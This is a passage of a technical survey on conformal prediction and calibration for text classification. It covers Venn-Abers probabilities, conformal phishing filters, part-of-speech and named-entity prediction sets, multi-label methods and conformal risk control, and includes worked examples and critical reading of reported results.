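Some systems need a probability more than a set of labels. A spam filter might delete messages with a spam probability above 95%, ask the user about those in a middle range, and leave the rest alone. This works only if the probabilities match how often such messages are actually spam. Vovk and Petej introduced Venn-Abers predictors, a relative of conformal prediction that produces such probabilities for tasks with two labels. Like conformal prediction, they assume exchangeability.

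They use isotonic regression, which fits a staircase that never goes down to a set of points. The split version works as follows:

1. Train a classifier and keep a calibration set apart.
2. Record the classifier's score and the true label (0 or 1) of every calibration text.
3. Compute the score of the new text. Add the text to the calibration set with the assumed label 0, fit the staircase, and read off its height at the new score. Call this p₀.
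4. Do the same with the assumed label 1 to get p₁.

The result is two probabilities that the label is 1. Suppose a new review scores 0.6, and six calibration reviews have the scores and labels below, where 1 means positive.

| Score | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 (new) | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 1 | 0 | ? | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fit if the new label is 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | **1/3** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
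| Fit if the new label is 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | **2/3** | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

Isotonic regression replaces neighbouring labels with their average wherever the labels fall as the score rises. In the first fit, the labels 1, 0 and 0 at scores 0.4 to 0.6 each become 1/3. The new review's probability of being positive therefore lies between 1/3 and 2/3. This interval is wide because one extra review among seven makes a large difference. It usually narrows with thousands of calibration texts.

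The method guarantees that one of the two probabilities, p₀ or p₁, is perfectly calibrated, meaning that among texts with a probability of 0.7, 70% are positive. The calibrated one is computed with the text's true label, which is not yet known. A system that needs a single probability can use p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁), which here gives 0.5.

In *Calibration of Natural Language Understanding Models with Venn-ABERS Predictors*, Giovannotti (2022) tested the method on four tasks with BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and DeBERTa. He measured expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into ten bins by probability and averages the gap between the predicted probability and the true frequency in each bin. The table gives the range across the four models. Its last column roughly estimates the error that a perfectly calibrated model would show by chance if its probabilities were spread evenly, which with ten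 bins is about 1/√n for n test texts.

| Task | Test texts | Error before | Error after | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate questions | 40,430 | 6.2–7.5% | 0.4–0.5% | 0.5% |
| Yes/no questions about a passage | 1,635 | 7.4–12.9% | 2.8–3.4% | 2.5% |
| Is the sentence grammatical? | 1,063 | 10.2–10.5% | 2.5–3.1% | 3.0% |
| Film-review sentiment | 2,210 | 4.0–7.3% | 2.4–3.4% | 2.1% |

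Giovannotti suggests that duplicate questions came out best because that task had by far the largest calibration set. Judging by the chance levels, the reason may instead be that it also had by far the largest test set. On all four tasks, the remaining error is close to the smallest the test could detect. If test-set size is the reason, the method did better than it appears to from the paper's figures.

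Calibration used 15% of the training data and changed the macro F1 score only slightly, with drops of up to two points in some cases and a gain of one in others. The output is still a probability, so someone has to choose the thresholds for action, and the method doesn't guarantee a particular error rate at those thresholds.

Giovannotti also ran a test relevant to any task where the labels simplify human opinion. In the film-review data, each original label is the average of several people's ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, and he rounded it to 0 or 1 for training. He then compared each model's probabilities with the original averages. Before calibration, the probabilities predicted these averages about as well as giving every review the mean rating, or worse, with R² between −0.27 and 0.01. After Venn-Abers calibration, R² rose to between 0.20 and 0.25. The calibrated probabilities therefore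 followed the strength of opinion somewhat better, but most of the variation remained unexplained.

### More than two labels

With many labels, a set that holds several of them can still be useful. If a support system sorts messages into sixty categories and the set for one message holds three, an employee can choose among three categories instead of sixty. Abstention is then a matter of degree, so the designer has to choose the set size at which a person takes over.

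The formula for the error rate of decisions, (α − P(empty)) / P(one label), also becomes only an upper limit on the error rate of single-label sets. A set with two labels out of sixty can omit the correct one, so some of the errors come from larger sets. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues suggest splitting such a task into yes-or-no questions, one per label, which makes the formula exact again for each question but not for the combined answer.

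Prediction sets can be small even when labelled data are scarce. Fisch and colleagues (2021) studied relation classification, the task of naming the relation between two things mentioned in a sentence, with only a few examples of each relation. They learned both the nonconformity score and the threshold from related tasks that had more data. Campos and colleagues report that the sets averaged fewer than two labels at 95% coverage.

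The right error level depends on how the prediction set is used. In *Conformal Predictor for Improving Zero-Shot Text Classification Efficiency*, Choubey, Bai and colleagues (2022) set it at 1%, because the slower model that makes the final choice cannot pick a label that the fast classifier has left out. This low error level makes the list of candidate labels longer and increases computing time.

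Emotion recognition in conversation means labelling each turn as angry, sad, neutral and so on. The classes are strongly imbalanced, because most turns in everyday talk are neutral. *Reliable uncertainty estimation in emotion recognition in conversation using conformal prediction framework* applies the split method to softmax scores and warns that overall performance figures can hide poor results on the rarer classes. Marginal coverage can hide them too. Successive turns in a conversation also depend on one another, unlike separate reviews. A thousand calibration turns from twenty conversations therefore carry much less information than a thousand from a thousand conversations, and coverage can vary more than the standard formula predicts.

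### Putting a limit on false alarms

Sometimes only one kind of mistake needs a strict limit. If a company receives 50,000 emails a day and 1% are phishing, a false-alarm rate of 1% sends almost 500 legitimate emails to security staff every day, about as many as there are phishing emails. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) limits that rate by using half of the class-conditional method. It calibrates on legitimate emails only, computes the p-value of the label "legitimate" for each new email, and flags the email if the p-value is at most α. If new legitimate emails are exchangeable with the calibration emails, the system flags at most a share α of them. The guarantee does not limit how many phishing emails the system misses.

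The system also uses the p-value to route each email. Emails with p-values above 0.10 pass without review, those between 0.01 and 0.10 go to an analyst, those between 0.005 and 0.01 go to a specialist, and the rest are blocked automatically. The upper cut-off for each treatment limits the share of legitimate email that gets that treatment or a stricter one.

This was tested on 39,935 public emails, including 2,000 legitimate ones used for calibration. The test compared a fine-tuned BERT with two language models that were only prompted for a probability of phishing. The table shows the results for a false-alarm limit of 1%, alongside those for an ordinary threshold chosen on validation data. Recall is the share of unwanted emails that the system flagged.

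| Model | Distinct scores | Ordinary threshold: false alarms, recall | Conformal: false alarms, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8%, 99.6% | 0.6%, 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0%, 93.8% | 0.8%, 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5%, 88.7% | 0.1%, 56.4% |

The conformal threshold kept every model within the limit, but the loss of recall ranged from negligible to severe. The language models gave round scores such as 0.8 and 0.95, so thousands of emails were tied. A threshold must include or exclude all emails with the same score, and for GPT-4o, including the next group would have exceeded the limit. The paper concludes that nobody should deploy that version.

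It is less clear that conformal prediction explains the gap between the two methods. A threshold that flagged only 1% of the 1,705 legitimate validation emails should not flag 4% of similar test emails. Most likely, many emails had scores tied at the ordinary threshold, and all of them were flagged. The conformal rule gave Claude the same threshold at a 5% limit as at 1%, which means that at least 5% of the calibration emails lay beyond the threshold that the ordinary method had picked. Careful handling of ties would probably have closed most of the gap, and *ConformalGuard* notes that an ordinary threshold chosen with hindsight can match the conformal one exactly. The practical advantage of the conformal p-value is that it handles ties correctly by construction.

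BERT's results support the same conclusion. In a simulation with 2% unwanted email, the conformal threshold cut false alarms from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails. But the ordinary threshold already met the 1% limit, which allows 98 false alarms among the 9,800 legitimate emails. The reduction came from a slightly stricter cut-off, which anyone could have chosen without conformal prediction.

Finer scores improved GPT-4o's results more than any change of threshold did. Averaging the answers from three runs with some randomness raised the number of distinct scores to 105 and recall to 73.2%, with false alarms at 0.5%. Breaking ties at random raised recall further, to 80%, but 17.2% of the decisions then depended on the random number, so an analyst could see the same email cleared one day and flagged the next. Both language models are well out of date by late 2026, and newer ones may give finer scores.

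The limit held only while the legitimate emails were similar to those used for calibration. When BERT was calibrated on legitimate emails from the Enron company and tested on those in the SpamAssassin collection, the false-alarm rate reached 2.1%, twice the limit. If attackers instead learn to write phishing emails that look legitimate, the false-alarm rate stays the same but recall falls, and the calibration data won't show this drop.

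## Tags for words and names

Many language programs label every word in a text instead of giving the whole text one label. In part-of-speech tagging, the program gives each word a tag such as noun, past-tense verb or preposition, and a prediction set lists the possible tags for one word. Named-entity recognition finds the names in a text and sorts them into types such as person, place and organisation. Its prediction set can list the possible types of one name or the possible labellings of a whole sentence. In text infilling, the program predicts a missing word, and the prediction set lists the words that could fill the gap.

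### Part-of-speech tags in the Brown Corpus

Dey, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for Text Infilling and Part-of-Speech Prediction*, used the Brown Corpus, a collection of 500 English documents with just over 57,000 sentences and a hand-assigned tag for every word. After some cleaning, 190 tags remained. The researchers randomly assigned 80% of the sentences to training, 10% to calibration and 10% to testing, and averaged the results over five such splits.

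They compared a tagger built on BERT with an added softmax layer against one built on a BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads the sentence once from each end and combines the two readings. For both, they used the plain score and set the threshold using the pooled words of all the calibration sentences.

| Confidence level | Tagger | Coverage | Sets with more than one tag | Average tags per set |
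|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | BERT | 99.90% | 35.8% | 2.63 |
| 99.9% | BiLSTM | 99.89% | 54.2% | 3.43 |
| 99% | BERT | 98.97% | 3.3% | 1.04 |
| 99% | BiLSTM | 99.03% | 15.7% | 1.27 |
| 95% | BERT | 94.99% | 0.0% | 0.96 |
| 95% | BiLSTM | 95.02% | 0.2% | 0.99 |

Coverage was on target throughout. At 99% confidence, BERT left fewer than 4% of the words with more than one tag, so a person could settle the doubtful cases fairly quickly. The task is easy, though. A program that gives each word its most common tag is right about 92% of the time, and BERT's top choice was right for 97.9% of the words.

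At 95% confidence, BERT's accuracy exceeds the coverage target, so about 4.3% of its sets are empty. These empty sets make up most of the permitted misses. Only about 0.7% of all words get a single wrong tag, compared with about 0.9% at 99% confidence. Someone who mainly wants to avoid wrong tags could therefore do slightly better at the lower confidence level, as long as a person tags the words with empty sets.

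These figures are all averages over words, so coverage for rare tags could be much lower. Setting a separate threshold for each tag at the 99% level would require at least about 100 calibration examples per tag, which some of the 190 tags may not have. Some words also may not have one right tag. Dey and colleagues point to historical languages, where experts do not always agree on a word's part of speech. A set of tags is sensible in such cases, but calibration still treats the one recorded tag as the truth.

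### Filling a gap from a whole vocabulary

For the infilling test, Dey and colleagues hid one random word in each sentence and had BERT predict it. The candidates were the 30,522 words and word pieces in BERT's vocabulary. The team calibrated on about 1,300 sentences and tested on 1,000.

| Confidence level | Coverage | Average words per set |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.8% | 177 |
| 90% | 89.8% | 44 |
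| 80% | 79.4% | 7.0 |
| 75% | 73.9% | 3.7 |

A list of 177 words is of little use. Many words can fit a gap, but only the writer's word counts as correct. BERT's first guess was right 54% of the time, and many of its other guesses were probably synonyms. BERT also tends to put nearly all the probability on one word, even when that word is wrong. The right word may then have a tiny probability, and a threshold low enough to include it also includes a great many others. The same problem occurs with sets of possible next words in text generation.

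They also tried the method on a transcript of a 2009 talk by Michelle Obama, in which speech-recognition software had failed to recognise some words. For a gap after the word "community", the 75% set held seven words, including the right one, "meeting". Where two neighbouring words were missing, both sets left out the right word. Both included it when BERT was given the other missing word, but a real user would not know that word. The guarantee does not apply to this use anyway, because the words that software fails to recognise are not a random sample.

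### From one word to a whole sentence

Programs that analyse grammar need the tags of a whole sentence, and one wrong tag can spoil the analysis. Dey and colleagues note that taggers with about 97% accuracy per word get every tag right in only 55–57% of sentences.

The same thing happens to coverage. Suppose a sentence has 20 words, and each word's set contains the right tag with 99% probability. The chance that at least one set misses is at most 20 × 1% = 20%, so the chance that every set contains the right tag is only guaranteed to be at least 80%. This is the union bound, which holds however the misses are related. If the misses were independent, the chance would be 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. If they always fell in the same few sentences, it could be as high as 99%.

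To guarantee 95% coverage for the sentence this way, the user has to divide the permitted 5% of misses among its 20 words, so each word needs 99.75% coverage. This makes the sets larger. BERT's sets in the Brown Corpus averaged 1.04 tags at 99% coverage and 2.63 at 99.9%.

Calibrating on the worst score in each sentence avoids this division:

1. For each calibration sentence, compute the score of every word's true tag and keep only the highest.
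2. Find the threshold q̂ from these sentence scores in the usual way.
3. For each word of a new sentence, put every tag with a score of at most q̂ into the set.

Every set in the new sentence contains the true tag exactly when the sentence's worst true-tag score is at most q̂, so the coverage theorem applies to the sentence as a whole. The method can also use a lower threshold when misses cluster in the same sentences. Suppose that, at some threshold, the sets miss 200 of the 20,000 true tags in 1,000 calibration sentences of 20 words each. If each miss falls in a different sentence, 20% of the sentences contain an error, but if the misses fall in only 40 sentences, 4% do, and the threshold meets the 95% target for sentences.

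### Why words cannot simply be pooled

Misses tend to cluster, because words in one sentence depend on each other. In "The old man the boats", "old" is a noun and "man" is a verb. A tagger that takes "man" for a noun will probably take "old" for an adjective, so one misreading produces two errors. Swapping words between sentences would break up such pairs, so pooled words are not exchangeable, and the proof of the coverage theorem does not apply to them.

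Coverage on the Brown Corpus still matched the target because the threshold came from thousands of randomly chosen sentences, and an average over that many is stable. A small project that takes its calibration words from a few dozen sentences is more likely to miss its target, as is one that takes its calibration turns from a few conversations.

Making the sentence the unit of calibration fixes this. The simplest way is to draw one random word from each calibration sentence. Coverage then holds for a random word from a new sentence, but most of the data go unused. The infilling test already had this form, because it hid one word per sentence. The worst-score method uses every word and gives a guarantee for the whole sentence. If a few errors per sentence are acceptable, conformal risk control can instead limit the average share of a sentence's words whose prediction sets miss the right tag.

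### Whole labellings for names

Another option is to treat all the tags in a sentence as one answer. Singer, Sengupta and Pazdernik (2026) build sets of complete labellings for named entities in *Uncertainty Quantification for Named Entity Recognition via Full-Sequence and Subsequence Conformal Prediction*. In the sentence "Washington beat Chicago", the names are probably either both teams or both places. A set of labellings can contain just those two readings, whereas a separate set of types for each name would also allow one name to be a team and the other a place.

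Each word either begins a name, continues one or lies outside any name. With four types of name, this makes nine tags, so a six-word sentence has 9⁶, or 531,441, possible labellings. The model includes a conditional random field, which scores each tag together with its neighbours to give a whole labelling a probability. A search keeps the 100 best labellings, and the method adds them to the prediction set, starting from the top, until the set reaches the threshold. If 100 are not enough, the method returns an uninformative set containing every possible labelling.

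They tested this on WikiNEuRal, a collection of Wikipedia text in nine languages whose labels are partly machine-made. With a 95% target, the plain score gave 96.8% coverage with 1.8 labellings per set, while the cumulative score gave 99.5% coverage with 45. The first few labellings often held most of the probability but fell just short of the threshold, so the set filled up with very unlikely ones. The cumulative score's advantage in simulations with ten labels does not carry over to this much longer list.

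Coverage was also weaker in sentences with several names, which the average did not show. To address this, Singer and colleagues built a separate set of types for each name and kept only the labellings that agreed with all the sets. They also raised the confidence level for each name to (1−α)^(1/s), where s is the number of names the model predicts in the sentence. With three names and a 95% target, the level for each name is 98.3%.

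| Names in the sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole labellings: coverage | 97.3% | 94.1% | 91.0% | 90.2% | 90.7% |
| Whole labellings: average set size | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Combined, same level for each name: coverage | 97.7% | 92.9% | 88.6% | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| Combined, raised level: coverage | 97.7% | 96.2% | 96.4% | 96.3% | 95.7% |
| Combined, raised level: average set size | 7.7 | 16.4 | 24.0 | 26.2 | 28.6 |

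Raising the level restored coverage, but a set of 24 labellings for one sentence is of little help to a person who has to choose among them. The formula is exact only if misses on different names are independent, and it uses the model's own count of the names, s, which may be wrong. The result is therefore good evidence for this dataset but not a strict guarantee.

Setting a separate threshold for each language worked better than using a single one. With a single threshold, coverage was 92.3% for Russian and 99.2% for Spanish. With separate thresholds, both were close to 96%. The Russian sets grew from 1.9 labellings to 6.7, while the Spanish sets shrank from 1.8 to 1.2. The larger Russian sets show users that the model is less reliable in that language.

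### Limiting the number of wrong names

All of these methods try to keep the right answer in the set, even if many wrong ones come with it. This is a poor bargain if, for example, a person must check every name before it enters a database. Fisch, Schuster and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Limited False Positives*, limit the wrong answers instead. The user picks a number k and gets one of two guarantees:

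E[false positives] ≤ k, or P(false positives ≤ k) ≥ 1 − δ.

The first limits the average number of wrong names per sentence. The second limits how often a sentence has more than k wrong names to a rate δ, which the user also picks. Within that limit, the method tries to find as many true names as possible. It works for sentences with several names or none, which don't have exactly one right answer.

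The candidates are stretches of text, each paired with a type. A 20-word sentence has 210 such stretches, or 840 candidates with four types. The version that limits the average works as follows:

1. A model estimates the probability that each candidate is a true name. Keep the B most probable, ranked from the top. The experiments used B = 100.
2. Form nested sets from the top candidate, the top two, the top three and so on.
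3. A small network estimates how many members of each set are wrong.
4. For any cut-off t, take the largest set in each of the n calibration sentences whose estimate is below t, and count the wrong names in these sets. Choose the highest t for which (B + total wrong names) / (n + 1) ≤ k.
5. For a new sentence, return the largest set whose estimate is below t.

The B in the formula accounts for the worst case, in which every candidate in the new sentence is wrong. With 999 calibration sentences and k = 0.5, the calibration sets may contain at most 400 wrong names in total. With k below 0.1, no cut-off qualifies. A shorter candidate list allows a stricter limit but may leave out true names. The guarantee holds even if the network's estimates are poor, although the method then finds fewer names.

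Fisch and colleagues tested this on 3,453 sentences from CoNLL, a standard collection of news text. They measured the share of true names found in each sentence and counted sentences without names as zero. Since 20.2% of the sentences have no names, the highest possible average is 79.8%. A conformal method that aimed to include every true name in 90% of sentences averaged 75.0%, with 0.77 wrong names per sentence. The new method found a high share of the names even under strict limits, and that share levelled off near the maximum.

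The method had little room to improve results on names in news text, because ordinary conformal sets already contained less than one wrong name on average. In a drug-screening task, ordinary sets contained 64 wrong molecules. The network in step 3 also made more difference in that task. With five wrong molecules allowed on average, the method found 36.1% of the suitable ones using the network, and 27.5% using the uncertainty of the least likely molecule in the set as the estimate instead.

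The method does not guarantee that it will find any given share of the names. A hospital that removes patients' names from records before sharing them would need such a guarantee, because a missed name does far more harm than a wrongly deleted word.

### Events, records and clinical text

Event extraction fills in a record, such as who bought which company, when and for how much. As with words in a sentence, if a record has five fields with 99% coverage each, the chance that all five sets contain the correct value is only guaranteed to be at least 95%. Calibrating on the worst field in each record would give a direct guarantee for the whole record.

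*PASC* (Kotte, 2026) applies the worst-score method to a chain of three programs that find a name, link it to a database entry and give it a type. With a 90% target, the reported coverage was 96.4%, compared with 93.4% for the union bound and 86.5% for separate calibration at 90% per step. However, the score for finding names uses the probability of the model's predicted tag, not the true tag. A text on which the model is confidently wrong therefore counts as covered, and the figures do not show how often the labels were right. The 96.4% is also suspiciously high. With 1,000 calibration texts and no tied scores, coverage should average at most about 90.1%, so many scores were probably tied. With an 80% target, coverage was only 76.6%.

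Few studies have applied conformal prediction to extraction so far, as the count of studies on large language models suggested. Singer and colleagues say its use for named entities has been limited, and they identify the 2022 method for limiting false positives as the closest earlier work.

Shrestha and Kim's clinical study used GPT-4.1 to extract structured facts from 1,000 US drug labels, and also covered radiology. Of the 110,664 items extracted from the labels, 97.7% were correct, but this figure does not account for facts the model missed. They found that the reliability of a model's confidence scores depended on the structure of the document, the kind of item and the type of model. A hospital should therefore not reuse a threshold from drug labels on radiology reports, and may need separate thresholds for different kinds of item within a report.

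## Several labels for one text

A news story can be about politics and the economy at the same time, and a comment can be both insulting and threatening. Classifiers for such texts usually replace the softmax with a separate sigmoid for each label, so the label probabilities need not add up to one. The right answer is a combination of labels, so a prediction can be partly right, and researchers have to decide what the guarantee should cover. The table compares three options, given K labels and an error level α.

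| Method | What the user gets | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Label powerset | A list of complete label combinations | The list contains the true combination with probability at least 1 − α |
| Binary relevance | "Present", "absent", both or neither for each label | The answer for any one label is right with probability at least 1 − α, and all K are right with probability at least 1 − Kα |
| Conformal risk control | One set of labels | On average, the set misses at most a share α of a text's true labels |

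### Every combination as one answer

The label powerset method treats each combination of labels as a separate class, so ordinary conformal prediction applies unchanged. *A Cross-Conformal Predictor for Multi-label Classification* (Papadopoulos, 2014) introduced this approach. The method gives the strongest guarantee of the three, but the number of combinations doubles with each added label, from 64 with six labels to 1,048,576 with twenty.

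In *A Deep Neural Network Conformal Predictor for Multi-label Text Classification*, Paisios, Lenc and colleagues (2019) tested conformal prediction on Reuters-21578, a collection of newswire stories from 1987. They kept only the 20 most frequent topics and used a convolutional network as the classifier. The error rates matched the targets, the classifier lost no significant accuracy, and they judged the prediction sets small enough to be useful. They called these results preliminary.

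Most of the same team then extended the work to all 90 topics. Maltoudoglou, Paisios and colleagues (2023), in *Well-calibrated Confidence Measures for Multi-label Text Classification*, score a combination by its distance from the classifier's probabilities:

s(x, Y) = (Σ_k |p_k − y_k|^r)^(1/r)

Here p_k is the probability of label k, and y_k is 1 if the combination Y includes that label and 0 otherwise. The researchers tried r = 2, 4 and 8. A higher r gives more weight to the worst single error. With r = 2, four labels each off by 0.4 score 0.8, the same as one label off by 0.8. With r = 8, the four small errors score only 0.48.

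Suppose a classifier gives a story probabilities of 0.9 for politics, 0.6 for economy and 0.1 for sport. With r = 2, {politics, economy} scores 0.42 and {politics} scores 0.62, while the other six combinations score about 0.99 or more. If the threshold q̂ is 0.70, the prediction set contains {politics, economy} and {politics}.

Scoring every combination is impossible with 90 labels. Even if no story has more than 15 topics, the largest number in the training data, there are about 5.7 × 10¹⁶ combinations. The faster procedure skips those that cannot qualify:

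1. Find the threshold q̂ from the calibration set as usual.
2. For a new text, start with the combination of all labels whose probability is above 0.5. No other combination has a lower score.
3. Switch the label whose probability is closest to 0.5, then the next closest, and so on, until the score exceeds q̂. Call the number of switches t.
4. Score only the combinations that differ from the starting one in fewer than t labels.

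The switches in step 3 raise the score as little as possible, so every combination with t or more changes must also exceed the threshold. In the example, one switch gives a score of 0.62 and two give 1.09, so t is 2 and the procedure scores four combinations instead of eight. The prediction set is the same as under a full search, so the guarantee still holds.

With BERT and r = 2, the procedure scored about two million combinations across the 3,019 Reuters test stories, or roughly 700 per story. Higher values of r gave smaller prediction sets but usually longer searches. In a collection of computer-science abstracts, 3.6% of the texts would have required more than 56 million combinations each at r = 8, which was too many for the computer's memory.

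Maltoudoglou and colleagues also ran tests on Czech newspaper articles. The table gives their results with BERT, including those for smaller versions of each dataset with only the 20 most frequent labels. An exact match means that BERT alone predicted the whole combination of labels correctly.

| Texts | Labels | True labels per text | Exact matches | Confidence level | Combinations per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
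| Reuters stories | 20 | 1.16 | 91.1% | 95% | 1.22 |
| Czech news | 20 | 1.96 | 70.3% | 95% | 46 |
| Paper abstracts | 20 | 1.95 | 56.5% | 95% | 50 |
| Reuters stories | 90 | 1.24 | 87.2% | 95% | 2.93 |
| Paper abstracts | 54 | 2.41 | 39.3% | 80% | 76 |

The size of the prediction set depends less on the number of labels than on how often the classifier gets the whole combination right. Reuters is an easy case because most stories have a single topic, but even there the average set for 20 topics grew to 13 combinations at 99% confidence. The median set was usually no larger than the average, so a few difficult texts with very large sets probably account for much of the average. A list of 76 combinations is a small fraction of the roughly one billion possible, but I doubt anyone would find it short enough to read easily.

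Error rates stayed close to their targets, although those for the abstracts were sometimes slightly higher. The researchers suggest that the huge number of label combinations makes the calibration set less suitable. Chance is a simpler explanation, because the coverage theorem does not depend on the number of classes. With only 1,000 abstracts in the test set, the measured coverage at 80% confidence would vary by more than one percentage point by chance.

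### Labels that occur together

The distance score looks at each label separately, although some labels often occur together and others almost never do. Papadopoulos's 2014 method can use this information by adding a penalty for unlikely pairs:

s(x, Y) = Σ_k |p_k − y_k|^r + λ Σ_{i<j} μ_ij y_i y_j

The parameter λ sets the size of the penalty, and μ_ij is 0 if labels i and j appeared together in the training data and 1 if they never did. Such an unseen pair can still enter the prediction set if the classifier gives both labels a high enough probability. The penalties come from the training data, not the calibration set, so the coverage guarantee still holds.

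The penalties rule out the shortcut above, because switching a label can now change the score by more than that label's own error. *Scaling multi-label conformal prediction with label interactions* (Najjar, Berthou and Vorobieva, 2025) uses a search tree instead. The search starts with no labels and adds them in order of probability. At each branch, it computes the lowest score that any combination further along could have, and abandons the branch if that score is above the threshold. As with the earlier procedure, the result is exact. Exactness matters to the researchers because they work at the aerospace company Safran and want methods that regulators could certify.

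The researchers tested the search on a collection of scientific papers with 130 subject labels and on US aviation incident reports with 63. In the papers, 96% of the label pairs never occurred together. The search built a set of 16,748 combinations for one paper in 2.6 seconds, and a set of 21,254 for one incident report in 1.9 seconds. It also handled an artificial example with 1,000 labels. However, each test used one deliberately difficult set of probabilities and a range of thresholds that the researchers picked by hand. The results are good evidence that the search is fast, but they do not include coverage or typical set size.

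Katsios and Papadopoulos (2024), in *Multi-label Conformal Prediction with a Mahalanobis Distance Nonconformity Measure*, use correlations between the classifier's errors instead. If e is the list of differences between the true labels and the predicted probabilities, the score is

s(x, Y) = √(eᵀ Σ⁻¹ e),

where the matrix Σ describes how the errors on different labels vary together. Suppose a classifier tends to underestimate "economy" and "markets" on the same stories. A combination that requires both errors is then less strange than two unrelated errors of the same size, and its score is lower. They report significantly smaller prediction sets than with the ordinary distance.

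A follow-up, *Incorporating Structural Penalties in Multi-label Conformal Prediction* (Katsios and Papadopoulos, 2025), added penalties for label combinations that differ from those seen before or have an unusual number of labels. The penalties cut the average set size by 30% on a music dataset, 82% on plant proteins and 39% on yeast genes, compared with the Mahalanobis score alone. None of these datasets contains text, and the gain on news topics could well be smaller or larger, depending on how regular the label combinations are. The software package MuLaConf includes both methods, so testing them on news topics would be fairly easy.

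Another approach tests groups of label combinations before individual ones. In *Multi-label Classification under Uncertainty*, Tyagi and Guo arrange the hypotheses in a tree and compute a conformal p-value for each. Their procedure limits the probability of rejecting even one true hypothesis, which gives the prediction set valid coverage. But Najjar and colleagues point out that the tree needs more than 2^K nodes for K labels, so it is impractical when there are many labels.

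### A separate calibration for each label

Binary relevance avoids combinations of labels by turning the task into K yes-or-no questions, one for each label. *Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays* (2025) describes a method that works equally well for text. It scores "present" as 1 − p_k and "absent" as p_k, and uses the calibration set to set a separate threshold for each label. Örnbratt and Hallberg Szabadváry (2025) applied this method to toxic comments in *Conformal LLM Multi-label Text Classification with Binary Relevance Approach*.

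Each label has its own guarantee, but errors add up across labels, as they do across the words of a sentence. With six labels at 95% confidence, up to 6 × 5% = 30% of texts can have at least one wrong answer, so all six answers are guaranteed to be right for only 70% of texts. The general bound in *Knowing what you know* (2020) is 1 − Kα, where K is the number of labels and α is the error rate allowed for each. The X-ray study used 11 labels at 90% confidence, which puts this bound below zero, so the method guarantees nothing about all 11 answers together.

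Dividing α by the number of labels restores the joint guarantee but requires much more calibration data. For 95% confidence across 90 topics, the error level for each topic is 0.05/90, or about 0.06%. A finite threshold at that level requires at least 1,799 calibration texts. The Reuters experiment had 999, so this method would have returned both "present" and "absent" for every topic of every story.

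The worst-score method used for tagging gives the joint guarantee without this division. It scores each calibration text by the largest gap between any label's probability and its true value, 0 or 1. This score is the limit of the powerset distance as r goes to infinity, but it needs no search because the user can check each label separately. However, one badly predicted label can raise the threshold for all the others.

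In the news example, a threshold of 0.70 under this score would make politics certain, leave economy undecided and rule out sport. A user could read this much more easily than a list of combinations. *Knowing what you know* proposes the same kind of output in general form, with an inner set of labels that are present and an outer set of labels that may be:

P(inner set ⊆ Y ⊆ outer set) ≥ 1 − α

Here the inner set is {politics} and the outer set is {politics, economy}.

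Rare labels again need class-conditional calibration, with each label having one threshold for texts that have it and another for texts that do not. *Uncertainty Quantification of Text Classification in a Multi-Label Setting for Risk-Sensitive Systems* (Hwang, Gudumotu and Ahmadnia, 2023) uses this calibration with a naive Bayes classifier to deal with imbalanced medical data.

At 95% confidence, class-conditional calibration needs at least 19 examples of each label. The 999 Reuters calibration stories carry about 1,240 topic labels, an average of 14 for each of the 90 topics, so most topics probably have too few. The powerset method does not solve this problem, because its guarantee is an average over all stories. BERT's F1 score on Reuters falls from 0.907 to 0.557 when every topic has equal weight, so many of the misses the guarantee permits are likely to involve rare topics.

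### Limiting the share of labels missed

Sometimes it is enough to find most of the true labels. An archive that tags stories for a search engine may accept a set with nine of ten correct topics, although the powerset method would count it as a complete miss. Conformal risk control replaces the all-or-nothing error with a loss that measures how bad the miss is. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, include every label with a probability of at least 1 − λ:

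C_λ(x) = {k : p_k ≥ 1 − λ}

The loss is the share of the true labels Y that the set leaves out:

ℓ(C_λ(x), Y) = 1 − |Y ∩ C_λ(x)| / |Y|

Raising λ can only add labels, so the loss can fall or stay the same but never rise. This is what it means for the loss to be monotone. Let R̂(λ) be the average loss on n calibration texts and B the largest possible loss, which is 1 here. The rule is to take the smallest λ that meets the limit:

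λ̂ = inf{λ : n/(n+1) · R̂(λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α}

If the texts are exchangeable and the loss at the largest λ is at most α, the expected loss on a new text is also at most α.

With n = 99, B = 1 and α = 0.1, the condition is 0.99 · R̂(λ) + 0.01 ≤ 0.1, so the calibration loss must be at most 0.0909. The table uses invented losses to show how the rule would choose among five cut-offs.

| Labels need a probability of | λ | Average share missed, R̂(λ) | Left side of the rule | Within 0.1? |
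|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.150 | 0.159 | no |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.112 | 0.121 | no |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.094 | 0.103 | no |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.088 | 0.097 | yes |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.041 | 0.051 | yes |

The rule gives λ = 0.8. At λ = 0.7 the average loss is below 10%, but not by enough to allow for the new text. The required margin shrinks as the calibration set grows. For 1,000 texts, Angelopoulos and Bates give the limit on the average loss as 9.91%.

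The proof starts from an imaginary user who also knows the new text's labels. This user picks the smallest λ for which the average loss over all n + 1 texts is at most α. The choice does not depend on the order of the texts, and the new one is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss is at most α. The real user does not know the new text's loss and assumes the worst case, B. This leads to the same λ or a higher one, which cannot increase a monotone loss, so the real user's expected loss is also at most α.

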